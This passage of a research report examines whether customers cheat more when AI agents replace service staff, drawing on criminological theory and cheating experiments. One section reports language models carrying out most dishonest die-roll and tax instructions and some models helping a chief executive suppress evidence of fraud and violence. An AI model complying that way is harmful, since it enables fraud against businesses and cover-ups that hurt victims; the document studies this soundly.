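# How user misconduct changes when AI systems replace service staff

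## Service staff as guardians and what the theory predicts

Cashiers, bus conductors, receptionists and call-centre workers help prevent fraud, theft, fare evasion, vandalism and abuse, partly because employers ask them to and partly just by being there. In this report, "misconduct" means any of these acts when the users of a service commit them. Criminologists have studied this protective role of service staff since the 1970s, mostly through routine activity theory, which explains a crime by who was and wasn't present when it happened. Companies are now giving such jobs to AI service agents, meaning AI systems that deal with customers in a role a human worker held or could hold. The theory makes some fairly definite predictions about how users will respond.

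At a department store's refund desk, for example, a man returns a £200 coat that he wore to a wedding. He has pinned the tags back on and plans to say he never wore it. The clerk's official task is to check the receipt, inspect the coat and return the money. But she also asks whether anything was wrong with it, and he has to answer while she looks at him. She may remember him from last month. She can also see the scarves, and a teenager who was about to pocket one notices her and doesn't. Two customers arguing about the queue keep their voices down in front of her. The number of refunds she processes per hour doesn't measure any of these effects.

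The store then installs an AI agent to handle returns. The man describes the coat in a chat window, uploads a photograph and leaves the parcel in a locker. Unlike the clerk, the agent can look up every return he has made in the past five years, and its performance doesn't vary from day to day. But it can't smell the coat, nobody questions him face to face, and nobody is standing nearby.

### Offender, target, guardian

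Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen so much between 1947 and 1974, even as the country grew richer. They argued that a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. They attributed the rise to changes in daily life that made such meetings more frequent, rather than to the psychology of offenders. There were more cars to steal and to escape in, and more women had taken paid work, which left more houses empty in the daytime. A guardian is a person or device, usually not a police officer, whose presence or action makes misconduct against a target less likely.

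On this view, the amount of crime can change even when people's character does not. The refund desk is such a case, because the customers and the coats are the same and only the guardian has changed.

The idea that honesty depends heavily on the setting is older than the theory. *Crime As Opportunity*, a 1976 British Home Office study by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, cites an experiment that Hartshorne and May reported in 1928. They gave some 11,000 children chances to cheat, steal and lie at home, at parties and in athletic competitions. A child who was dishonest in one setting was not reliably dishonest in a slightly different one, and very few were honest throughout. The children's behaviour also depended on which teacher was in charge and how closely they were supervised. Mayhew and colleagues also write that thefts go up as shop assistants give customers less attention, but they offer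 this as an illustration and didn't test it.

### Handlers and place managers

The 1979 version of the theory had a single protective role. Felson's *Those Who Discourage Crime* (1995) uses three, following a division the criminologist John Eck proposed in 1994. Guardians in the narrow sense watch over targets. Handlers watch over potential offenders, usually because they know them, as a parent or a friend does. Place managers are responsible for how a location is run, and they set and enforce its rules. Felson's examples include receptionists, bus drivers and restaurant managers.

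The refund clerk is a guardian of the till and a place manager for her corner of the shop floor. She can also act somewhat as a handler for customers she knows. Felson gives the example of an employee who has a personal tie with a customer and can therefore get him to leave without trouble when he turns up drunk. This builds on Felson's earlier idea that social bonds give each person a "handle", which anyone who recognises him can grasp, so handling requires both a bond and recognition. An AI agent with access to customer accounts can recognise customers more reliably than any clerk. But the man with the coat has no bond with it, and he probably doesn't expect it to tell his family what he did.

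Felson also ranks the people who discourage crime by how directly responsible they are for doing so. Owners and their families and friends have personal responsibility. Employees with orders to look after something have assigned responsibility, like the clerk at a jewellery cabinet who must watch each piece she takes out and lock the cabinet afterwards. Employees with some other job have diffuse responsibility, like an accountant who, on her way to lunch, notices someone hovering near the goods and asks if she can help. Bystanders have only general responsibility. Felson expects people lower in the ranking to do less and to act less directly, and a thief has probably left if it takes several conversations to find someone willing to step in.

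A retailer that replaces a refund clerk with software will normally list her assigned duties and build those in. Her diffuse duties (the scarves, the queue) were never in the job description, so no one has a particular reason to transfer them.

Criminologists sometimes use "place manager" for an organisation as well as for its employees. *Place Managers and Crime Places*, an encyclopedia article, applies the term to people and organisations that own or operate specific locations, from office towers to buses, and gives them four functions: organising space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. The article explains why a few places have a great deal of crime, and most have little or none, by how their managers carry out these functions. Under this definition, the department store is itself the place manager. The clerk was one of its means of regulating conduct, and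 the decision to do without her is also place management, even if no one at the store thought of it that way.

### What makes a guardian capable

The word "capable" makes the 1979 formula hard to test. If a theft happens in front of a clerk, a defender of the theory can always reply that she wasn't capable, and then no observation could count against the theory. Researchers have also measured guardianship in whatever way their data allowed. Some counted the people in a household or the hours when somebody was at home. Others counted burglar alarms, which arguably harden the target and have little to do with guardians. Hollis, Felson and Welsh (2013), in *The capable guardian in routine activities theory*, acknowledge that people have interpreted and stretched the original idea in many ways over more than thirty years, and they propose a refined definition.

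This circularity can be avoided by stating beforehand what a capable guardian does. In *Guardians on Guardianship*, Reynald (2010) drew on interviews with 255 residents of thirteen neighbourhoods in The Hague and a nearby village, and identified a willingness to supervise, an ability to detect potential offenders and a willingness to intervene. With availability added, guardianship can be divided into being present, watching and intervening.

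Roughly a third of the residents she interviewed said they would ever confront somebody in person, and the true share may be lower because people may have wanted to look good to an interviewer on their doorstep. Fifteen per cent said they paid no attention to their street. Of the 217 who did pay attention, 9% would ignore anything suspicious, 11% would keep watching but do nothing more, 41% would call the police or another authority, 16% would step in themselves, and 23% would either call or step in, depending on how serious it looked. Those who would act cited a sense of responsibility or training in police and security work. Fear of getting hurt held people back. A clerk has a duty and perhaps some training, so she may be more likely to step in than the average resident, but she has the same reasons to avoid a fight.

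Elffers (2023), in *On preventive guardianship*, focuses almost entirely on the guardian's presence. He separates the imminence phase of a crime, when the offender is still deciding whether to commit it, from the actual phase, when he is carrying it out. Preventive guardianship works in the imminence phase, through what the offender believes. For example, a bicycle thief sees you leave your house and walks round the block looking innocent, and you never learn that you prevented a theft. Elffers sets aside the question of whether you would have dared to stop him.

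I don't think these two accounts conflict as much as they seem to.

 

Reynald notes in a footnote that an occupied house may deter a burglar even if the occupant pays no attention to the street, but such an occupant does not protect the empty house next door. Similarly, a shop clerk's presence protects the refund desk even when she isn't paying attention, but the scarves are safe only if she looks up now and then.

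An AI agent is an unusual case on these dimensions. It takes part in the transaction without being in the room. It can check every word the customer types against every past order, so it can watch more closely than any clerk, but only what passes through the channel. It intervenes by refusing, delaying or passing the case to a person. None of the research so far studied anything like this; it covered burglars, car thieves and residents of Dutch streets. The division into presence, watching and intervention still applies reasonably well, as does Elffers's point that the offender's belief is what matters. Only studies of AI agents can establish whether users believe that an agent is checking, or care how it judges them.

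### A decision rule

One can write the user's choice as a comparison of sums of money. He misbehaves when

gain > p × F + m

Detectability, p, is how likely he thinks it is that this particular act will be discovered, and F is the penalty he expects if it is. The moral and social cost of the act, expressed in pounds, is m. It includes guilt, which he would feel even when alone, and perceived social judgment, which is his sense that whoever he is dealing with can think badly of him. Nobody does this sum at a counter, but the simplified formula separates factors that are easy to confuse.

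The figures in the table are invented. The gain is the £200 refund on the coat, and F is £500, which might stand for a ban from the store and some trouble with the police.

| Refund desk | p | p × F | m | Total cost | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.10 | £50 | £170 | £220 | Stays honest |
| AI agent, same detectability | 0.10 | £50 | £100 | £150 | Cheats |
| AI agent, higher detectability | 0.25 | £125 | £100 | £225 | Stays honest |

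With these numbers, replacing the clerk with an AI agent changes the user's decision only when the gain is between £150 and £220. A user who stands to gain £100 stays honest at both desks, and one who stands to gain £400 cheats at both. At the AI desk the break-even value of p is 0.2, so the store needs users to believe that it catches more than one in five cheaters. If the store left p at 0.1 and raised only the penalty, F would have to exceed £1,000.

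Under the rule as written, the man keeps his £200 even when the store catches him. If the store takes the money back, the left-hand side becomes (1 − p) × gain. All three outcomes in the table stay the same, but the break-even p at the AI desk drops to about 0.14.

The man becomes dishonest mainly because m falls from £170 to £100. He would have stayed honest if it had fallen by less than £20. Elffers gives some support for a large social term when he suggests that disapproval may weigh more heavily than the formal threat of punishment. But he means disapproval from partners, children, colleagues and friends, and a refund clerk is none of these. Cheating experiments with real money try to measure how much a stranger's opinion matters, and how much of that effect remains when a machine replaces the stranger. Excuses also lower m, as when a thief at a self-checkout blames the scanner.

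Under the rule, p can also rise or fall independently of m. The agent's access to five years of returns raises the true chance of detection, but it raises p only if the man knows about that access.

### Displacement

If the store does tighten its checks at the AI desk, some of the cheating will stop and some will go elsewhere. Displacement is the movement of misconduct to another place, time, method or target after one opportunity closes. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish "specific" displacement, within one kind of offence, from "general" displacement into other kinds. When burglar alarms become common in a rich suburb, they expect burglars to learn how to disable them or to pick houses without them, but not to take up bank robbery, which needs a team and carries much greater risks.

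Their evidence comes from steering-column locks, which manufacturers fitted to all new cars in Britain from January 1971. In a London sample, cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of those illegally taken in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973. The risk to a new car fell by about two-thirds. Over the same years the risk to older, unprotected cars nearly doubled, and the researchers think it most likely that part of this increase came from thieves turning to easier targets. Car theft in London as a whole was about 80% higher in 1974 than in 1970. West Germany, by contrast, required anti-theft devices on all cars, old and new. Thefts there in 1963, the first full year with every car protected, were 62% below those in 1960, the last full year with none protected.

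The British locks looked very effective in the theft figures for new cars but useless in the figures for all cars. Looking at only one set of figures could be just as misleading for refunds. A store that puts strong checks on its AI agent but leaves its telephone line lax is closer to the British case than to the German one, so it should measure losses across every channel before concluding that the checks worked.

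Automating a service often creates an opportunity for misconduct where none existed. Misconduct can then shift to the automated channel through self-selection, because dishonest users tend to choose the channel where cheating is easier or more comfortable. This shift can happen even if no additional people decide to cheat.

### Six predictions

The following predictions follow from combining the protective roles with the decision rule. They assume, for now, that the clerk being replaced did the protective part of her job reasonably well.

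1. Deceit and theft by users rise. The social part of m shrinks when the person across the counter goes, and p may shrink too if users think that nobody is checking. The increase should come mostly from people near the margin and from gains of middling size, since committed thieves were cheating already. If m turns out not to depend on who is across the counter, and p hasn't fallen, there should be no increase.

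2. Attacks on staff fall, because the target has gone. This is close to arithmetic, and it doesn't imply that customers have become any calmer. Their anger may land on the machine, or on the one employee who remains to deal with its failures.

3. Damage and harm between customers rise where nobody else watches. The condition is important. A crowded shop has bystanders, and a station platform at midnight may have none. The bus study by Mayhew and colleagues found more damage in the parts of the vehicle that the crew could not easily supervise. For an AI agent that works only by chat or telephone, with no premises attached, this prediction has nothing to apply to.

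4. Dishonest users choose the unstaffed channel. Imagine 1,000 refund customers, 40 of them dishonest, split evenly between a clerk and an AI agent (these numbers are invented too). If the 40 split evenly as well, each desk has a cheating rate of 4%. If 15 of the 20 dishonest customers at the clerk's desk switch to the agent and 15 honest customers switch the other way, the rates become 7% at the agent and 1% at the clerk, and the store's total is exactly what it was.

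5. Theft and collusion by staff fall. A refund clerk can pay out on a coat that never came back, or wave a friend through. In the terms of the theory she is then a possible offender who spends all day beside a suitable target. Removing her closes that opportunity, though whoever configures the AI agent or approves its exceptions keeps a version of it.

6. The effect shrinks when detection is likely and known. In the worked example, the loss of the clerk's disapproval stops mattering once p passes 0.2. A hidden check, however good, recovers money afterwards but does nothing in the phase when the user is still deciding.

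A high rate of cheating at an AI desk could mean that the same people cheat more there, or that people who already cheated have moved there from other channels. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to assign people to a channel or obtain figures for all channels combined. Much field data on automated services meets neither condition, so a high rate at an unstaffed desk is weaker evidence for the first prediction than it seems.

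### When the staff are the problem

The main objection is that real clerks are often very different from the one in the example. A real clerk may be on her phone, or be the cousin of the man with the coat, or have been so rude to him that he is now shouting at her. These failings change the predictions in different directions.

Guardians in general are often inattentive. Elffers reports a 2011 survey of about 4,800 Dutch people in which the median respondent was at home 70% of the week, nights included, and kept an eye on the surroundings for 25% of that time. Multiplying the two medians roughly suggests that somebody is at home and watching for less than a fifth of the week. This doesn't trouble Elffers much, because an offender usually can't tell who is paying attention and may fear a guardian who is asleep or doesn't exist.

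Under the decision rule, his reply depends on customers being unable to tell careful clerks from careless ones. Say one clerk is careful, with a p of 0.15, and another is careless, with a p of 0.05. A customer who can't tell them apart uses the average of 0.1, faces a cost of £220 and stays honest at both desks, while one who can tell them apart goes to the careless clerk, where the cost is £195, and cheats. So the argument holds best for strangers and passing trade. Regular customers learn which clerk never looks inside the bag. They may learn an AI agent's habits even faster, since the same system can serve every customer and people who find a gap can tell others.

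In the example, the cost is still £195 with a careless clerk, compared with £150 with the AI agent, because the user has to lie to a person. If people do find that uncomfortable, the first prediction holds even when staff are fairly inattentive.

This prediction fails when the clerk is in on the fraud. In that case p is close to zero and her approval probably lowers m as well, so almost any AI agent would be an improvement. Where such collusion is common, staff theft could fall by more than customer cheating rises, which would reduce total losses.

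Provocation is harder to fit into the rule, because a man who screams at a clerk gains nothing to which one could sensibly assign a value. Elffers notes that situational crime prevention, the practical school that grew up around routine activity theory, treats provocations and excuses as separate targets, alongside effort, benefits and risks. A clerk who treats an honest customer as a suspect may provoke the abuse she then receives, and may also make cheating feel like getting even. An AI agent removes that source of provocation but adds another if it repeats the same refusal six times.

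The right comparison for these predictions is therefore with the staff who actually worked at the desk. An experiment that compares an AI agent with a conscientious human will tend to overstate the rise in cheating at a store whose clerks were bored or dishonest. In such a store, the effects in the first and third predictions should be weak and might reverse, while the effect in the fifth should be strong. The second prediction hardly depends on how good the clerks were, since even a bad clerk can be a victim.

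## Cheating experiments with money at stake

People who cheat may also lie about it, so surveys are a poor way to find out whether people lie more to machines. Economists instead ask people to toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result, and pay them more for reporting some results than others.

If one person reports seven wins in ten coin tosses, nobody can tell whether they were lucky or lying, but lying can be detected across a group. A few hundred people tossing fair coins will win very close to half the time, so if they report winning 60% of the time, some of them lied. The same method works with dice. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) describes the original dice experiment, by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, in which people won the number they reported in units of money, except that a six paid nothing. Honest reports would be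 spread evenly across the six numbers and earn 2.5 units on average, so a shortage of sixes points to lying.

The cheating rate follows from the share of tosses that a group reports as wins, which can be called r. Assume that nobody reports a win as a loss, and that people report a fraction c of their losses as wins. Then r = 0.5 + 0.5c, which rearranges to

c = (r − 0.5) / 0.5

A group that reports 62% wins has therefore misreported 24% of its losses as wins. This figure doesn't show how many members cheated. About a quarter of them may have claimed ten wins out of ten, or all of them may have misreported about one loss in four.

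Privacy is also useful because, if nobody can discover the lie, p in the decision rule is zero and only m, the moral and social deterrent, holds people back. When two groups in such an experiment differ only in who receives their reports, a difference in cheating should come from m.

### A person, a recording and a form

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) reports two experiments with 848 people in total. The first tested 468 students in Zurich, in two waves a year apart. Each student tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every toss they reported as a win.

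The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four reporting channels. Students either called an experimenter on Skype without video, typed to an experimenter in a Skype chat, called an automated system that played the experimenters' recorded voices, or filled in an online form. In every channel, they reported each toss only as "heads" or "tails." The experimenters knew every student's name and had promised not to ask questions about the results.

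| Wave | Channel | Recipient | Students | Reported wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Phone call | Person | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| 2013 | Text chat | Person | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| 2013 | Online form | Machine | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| 2014 | Phone call | Person | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| 2014 | Recorded voice | Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| 2014 | Online form | Machine | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

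Across both waves, the cheating rate was 7.6% by phone and 23.4%, about three times as high, on the form. The gap appeared in both waves, but its exact size is uncertain. In the first wave, the 95% confidence intervals for reported wins correspond to cheating rates of 0–14% by phone and 16–32% on the form.

Honesty did not differ significantly between chat and phone, where students dealt with a person, or between the recorded voice and the form, where they dealt with a machine. So a recorded human voice did not make students as honest as a live person did. Whichever channel they used, the students also knew that people were running the study and would pay them. A store that replaces its clerk with an AI agent and has someone read the transcripts later probably shouldn't expect that reader to keep customers as honest as the clerk did.

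The rates above imply that the threefold rise in cheating increased the average payment by only about 15%, from about 10.76 francs by phone to 12.34 francs on the form. An honest student would earn 10 francs on average. Even on the form, students left more than three-quarters of the money from their losing tosses unclaimed, though they could have taken it without any risk. Most of m seems to remain when no person receives the report, at least at these stakes.

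The size of the lies also differed. Chance alone gives 5.5% of people eight or more wins out of ten. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easy to believe even when false, were about equally common with either recipient and more common than chance predicts. Students apparently told small lies to both but were more willing to tell large ones to a machine. If customers do the same, a refund clerk will deter implausible stories better than minor exaggerations.

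Maréchal and colleagues think that people want to look honest to whoever is listening, which is close to what this report calls perceived social judgment. They asked 156 people online to imagine taking part. These people expected to care much less (about 1.5 standard deviations) about the experimenter's opinion when calling the machine. They also guessed that real participants had claimed 5.9 wins by phone and 7.3 to the recording. The true averages were 5.4 and 6.0, so they were right about the direction but more than doubled the gap. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask customers how they would treat an imaginary AI clerk.

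Some students may not have believed that their lies were undetectable, and may have feared a person more than a machine. If so, cautious students should have cheated less and reacted more strongly to having a person on the line, but the data showed neither pattern clearly. Time pressure isn't a promising explanation either, since students reported very little of it and almost exactly the same amount in both conditions.

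### Cheaters who prefer the form

The first experiment assigned people to channels, so it couldn't show which channel cheaters choose. Maréchal and colleagues gave 380 other students that choice. Everyone first tossed a coin ten times and reported the results on the same online form. They then tossed it ten more times and chose whether to report the new results by phone or by form.

The students split almost evenly between the phone and the form, with 50.5% choosing the phone. But each additional win in the first round was associated with a 3.8 percentage point higher chance of choosing the form. The increase was 5.9 points per win when counting only wins above five, where cheating is more likely. This is experimental support for prediction 4, self-selection.

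The sorting was fairly weak, though. On a line through the averages with the 3.8-point slope, about 46% of students who reported five wins would choose the form, compared with about 65% of those who reported ten. In the invented refund example, by contrast, 35 of the 40 dishonest customers ended up with the AI agent. Cheaters' true preference for the form may be stronger than the slope suggests, because some high scorers were honest but lucky, which shrinks the measured difference.

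The researchers suggest that firms could offer both channels and concentrate their audits on people who avoid human contact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers are cheats who choose between the channels as the ten-win students did, and the 900 honest customers choose as the five-win students did. Then 65 cheats and 414 honest people use the form, while 35 cheats and 486 honest people phone. Cheats make up almost 14% of form users and less than 7% of callers, which might help an auditor decide where to look first. But a store that treated all form users as suspects would wrongly suspect 414 honest customers, about six out of every seven people who used the form.

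Dishonest people may also avoid the phone for reasons unrelated to lying, such as shyness. This matters to a store that wants to know why its AI channel has more fraud, though not much to an auditor, who needs only the correlation. The researchers estimate that unmeasured traits would need to be about 35 times as influential as the measured ones to explain away the result. That is somewhat reassuring, but the only measured traits were age, sex, nationality and field of study, none of which has an obvious connection to shyness.

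Only a random quarter of the students were invited to report their second set of tosses, and 88 did so. Those who had chosen the phone reported 59.7% wins and those who had chosen the form reported 65.9%, which correspond to cheating rates of roughly 19% and 32%. Some students therefore cheated even with a person on the line, and callers cheated more than callers had in the first experiment, possibly because honest students were less likely to come back or because practice makes cheating easier.

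### When someone checks the reports

People who lie at a real refund desk sometimes get caught. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added this risk in an experiment with 170 students in Paderborn, Germany. Each student drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and then reported a number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported, up to €90.

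The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2. By counting the leftover cards after each session, the researchers could therefore identify individual cheats, which nobody can do with private coin tosses.

Before paying the winner, either an experimenter or an algorithm randomly decided whether to check the card. Reporting a higher number made a check more likely, and if the check exposed a lie, a bigger lie made punishment more likely. A punished winner received only €7.50 times the true number. For a student holding a 2, these rules work out as follows.

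| Number reported | Prize if not punished | Chance of punishment | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | €30 | 0% | €30 |
| 3 | €45 | 10% | €42 |
| 4 | €60 | 20% | €51 |
| 5 | €75 | 30% | €57 |
| 6 | €90 | 40% | €60 |

The biggest lie had the highest expected return, whether a human or a machine did the checking. Half the groups learned the rules in advance. The others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check and whether to punish.

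With known rules, 48% of students cheated when a human did the checking and 49% when the algorithm did. Those who cheated overstated their cards by an average of 2.3 under the human and 2.4 under the algorithm, a difference easily explained by chance. With hidden rules, 40% cheated under the human and 58% under the algorithm, but cheating rates did not differ significantly across the four groups. Cheaters in the hidden-rules groups overstated their cards by an average of 3.1 under the human and 3.7 under the algorithm, a difference that was significant in the researchers' main test (p = 0.044). Nearly half of all students checked by the algorithm under hidden rules reported a 6, compared with about a fifth of those checked by a human under hidden rules.

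That test uses only people who cheated, 82 across the whole experiment and 39 in the comparison under hidden rules. Besides the small numbers, this selection is a problem because the students who cheat under a human may differ from those who cheat under an algorithm, even though random assignment makes the full groups comparable. If the human checker scares off timid cheats, for example, only bold ones remain in that group. Protte and Mir Djawadi also ran the test with honest students included. The average overstatement was then 1.2 under the human and 2.2 under the algorithm, still a significant difference (p = 0.030). So the finding doesn't depend on dropping honest students, though it would be good to see it in a larger sample.

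Fear of detection probably doesn't explain the difference. Students in every group thought humans made more errors than machines and had more discretion. If they had been thinking mainly about getting caught, they should have told bigger lies to the human. A lower m under the algorithm is a better explanation. The researchers suggest that lying to a machine under vague rules may feel more like gambling than deceiving someone.

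The result with known rules fits prediction 6, that the effect of replacing a person shrinks when detection is likely and known. But nobody in this experiment lied directly to a person. Even in the human groups, students typed their numbers into a computer, and the experimenter later checked only the winner. They had much less contact with the person than participants did on the phone in Zurich, which could also explain why replacing the human checker made so little difference.

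Under the published rules, lying was profitable on average, and about half the students lied. A store that publishes its check won't stop customers from lying if they can still expect to profit from it. But the experiment suggests that keeping an algorithm's rules secret can backfire, because people don't necessarily assume that a check they know little about is likely to catch them.

### Chatbots, robots and avatars

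A recorded voice and a die-checking algorithm are very different from an AI agent that holds a conversation. In *Man vs. Machine*, Biener and Waeber (2020) came closer by having people report a private random draw to a chatbot or a human. They also varied whether the chatbot or human showed agency, roughly the ability to act and decide independently. People were least honest with a chatbot that couldn't show agency and most honest with a human who could. In their journal article, *Would I lie to you?* (2024), signs of agency made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots.

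This supports the Zurich finding about people and machines, but the results for online forms conflict. In Biener and Waeber's article, people were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a human, whereas in Zurich the form produced the most cheating. Two older experiments that Maréchal and colleagues cite, by Abeler and colleagues and by Conrads and Lotz, also found no significant difference between telephone and computer. The Zurich researchers object that these studies changed the medium and the human presence at the same time. They are right, but their own comparison of phone and form also changed both, and it found a large difference.

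"Machine" is therefore probably too broad a category. People may treat a form as official paperwork and a chatbot as something that only pretends to listen, although none of these experiments tested that idea. An AI agent at a refund desk is more like the chatbot than the form, and the chatbot results are less encouraging for a store than the form results. However, Biener and Waeber's first results date from 2020, before fluent chatbots were widely available.

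Robots have reduced cheating more, at least as observers. Maréchal and colleagues mention a 2015 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which a humanlike robot that monitored people reduced cheating about as much as a human observer. *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot*, a 2022 study by Petisca and colleagues with 123 participants, used a robot that intervened when people cheated. According to Protte and Mir Djawadi, people cheated less with the robot present than when alone.

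In *(Not) alone in the world*, Mol, van der Heijden and Potters (2020) had people play 30 rounds of a cheating game in a virtual room, with no chance of detection. Some were alone. Others shared the room with a computer-generated figure, or avatar, that either stared at them or sat in a corner looking at its smartphone. People cheated less with the staring avatar than with the distracted one, but no less than people who were alone. Mol and colleagues suggest that an uninterested bystander may make cheating feel more acceptable.

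Petisca's robot visibly noticed cheating, so it may have worked by raising p. The avatar could affect only m, and it did not reduce cheating compared with an empty room. The studies differ in too many other ways to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the view that a machine deters people mainly when they believe it can catch them. Experiments with pictures of watching eyes, an even weaker signal, have produced conflicting results.

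In *“No Chit Chat!” A Warning From a Physical Versus Virtual Robot Invigilator* (2022), students sat a mock exam supervised by either a physical or a virtual robot. Cheating was rare in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Both robots may have deterred cheating, or few students may have seen a reason to cheat in an exam that didn't count.

### Getting someone else to cheat

In the experiments so far, participants told the lies themselves. A customer can also ask an AI system to lie for him, either his own assistant or the store's agent. He might, for example, ask the store's agent to record a worn coat as faulty. Customers make such requests of clerks too, and some clerks refuse.

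*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines both the requests people make when delegating to AI and the AI's responses. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting a six every time raised the bonus from 35 to 60 cents. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

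Other participants had to leave the reporting to a simple program. Honesty fell to about 75% when they wrote exact rules for it, about 50% when they picked example data for it to learn from, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, compares this to asking someone to minimise your tax bill and then looking the other way.

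The figure for the dial needs some care because the dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. Someone who turned it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the result. But people weren't just choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of those who cheated this way cheated as much as the dial allowed. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what random choice would give. The direction of the result is believable, but an intermediate setting is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false report.

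The experiments with language models are closer to an AI service. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent, and the two sets of instructions were about equally dishonest. In a second task, people declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%. So participants were hardly more willing to ask a machine to cheat than a person.

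Human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die task and 26% in the tax task, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, carried out 93% and 61%, according to the Max Planck Society. Across all four models in the research, compliance ranged from 58% to 98%, compared with roughly 25–40% for people.

At these rates, if 100 users ask for full cheating in the die task, human agents comply 42 times and GPT-4 complies 93 times. Successful cheating more than doubles without any user becoming less honest. The decision rule omits this effect because it covers only the user's choice, not that of a second person whose cooperation he may need. A clerk who refuses to write "faulty" on the form prevents a fraud whatever the customer thinks of her. However, the agents in the experiment worked for the person instructing them, whereas a store's agent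 works for the store and usually has different orders.

The researchers also tried adding warnings, but general statements about fairness and integrity had little effect on most models. The most effective warning flatly prohibited misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's message. Köbis and colleagues consider this discouraging because nobody can write a specific prohibition for every possible misuse. A store has an easier task than the maker of a general-purpose model, because it knows which lies to expect at a refund desk and can prohibit each one.

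The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the two tasks on current ones. The closest newer evidence comes from *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which tested each model ten times on a scenario where a company's chief executive tells an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. Compliance still depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and GLM 4.7 never refused.

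Both studies tested two of the older models, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 mostly complied in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused to cover up the crimes, but without warnings it carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully at dice. A model's refusal to help hide a violent crime is therefore weak evidence of whether it will help with a small lie for money. Refund fraud is probably more like cheating at dice than like hiding a violent crime.

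### Students, small sums and fluent AI

Two kinds of doubt remain about applying these results to a shop: the people and stakes were unusual, and so were the machines.

The participants in Zurich and Paderborn were students, who tend to cheat more than older people do. Köbis and colleagues used a broader American sample, but the stakes were cents. The Paderborn prize was larger, but only one participant per session won it. Absolute cheating rates also depend on the task. The American participants saw their rolls on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling in full privacy. These rates therefore don't show that a quarter of customers, or 5% of them, will cheat an AI agent. Differences between randomly assigned groups in the same experiment are more informative, because the groups come from the same pool of participants and face the same stakes.

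Maréchal and colleagues list studies in which people who cheated at these tasks were also more likely to break prison rules, misbehave at school, stay away from work, dodge fares or sell adulterated milk. These studies are good evidence that the tasks measure something real about people. They are weaker evidence about the effect of replacing a person with a machine, because none of them shows that this affects cheating over a fare or a refund in the same way as cheating over a coin toss.

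Higher stakes could change the effect in either direction. The gain in Zurich was at most 20 francs, and the £200 coat is worth roughly ten times that. A bigger gain tempts more people, but it may also make a lie harder to excuse, and if the gain is large enough, the clerk's opinion may matter little compared with the money. Under the decision rule, the channel should matter most for medium-sized gains, but none of these experiments varied the stakes widely enough to find where that range begins or ends.

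*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) is one of the few experiments with a recent, fluent AI model and real money. Some of its 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person, or with nobody. Neither adviser changed how people split the money. The study measured generosity rather than cheating, and its AI gave advice instead of receiving a claim, so it can't confirm or refute the Zurich result. It does suggest that talking to a human isn't enough by itself to improve people's behaviour.

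The obvious next experiment is to repeat the Zurich task with a modern voice agent instead of the recording, but no one seems to have published such a study yet. The recording could only prompt for heads or tails, while a current agent can respond to what people say, remember earlier claims and ask about an unlikely run of luck. Users might then feel judged, or they might only think that the agent could catch them.

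The Zurich students also knew that nobody would question them. A refund clerk normally asks questions, and having to invent answers on the spot is part of what makes lying to a clerk unpleasant. The students were more honest with a person who only listened than with a machine, and the difference may be larger when a clerk asks what was wrong with the coat. An AI agent can ask that too, but none of these experiments measured how much more honest the question would make people.

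## Scenario experiments with imagined AI staff

Marketing researchers have studied how customers treat AI staff mostly by asking people to imagine the encounter. Participants read a short story set in a shop, a restaurant or an airline's claims department, in which they could profit by keeping quiet about a mistake or exaggerating a loss. A person handles the transaction in some versions of the story, and an AI system does in others. Participants then say what they would do. Nobody gains or loses money, and participants usually don't talk to an AI.

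These scenario experiments resemble a real refund desk more closely than coin-toss experiments do. Each participant normally reads only one version of the story, so few are likely to guess that the researchers are comparing human staff with AI. The drawback is that participants lose nothing by saying they would report an error.

### Errors in the customer's favour

In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 128 adults to imagine a restaurant bill that was too low. Participants answered on a 7-point scale, where 7 meant they definitely wouldn't take advantage of the mistake. They averaged 5.00 if a waitress had brought the bill and 4.12 if an AI system had sent it.

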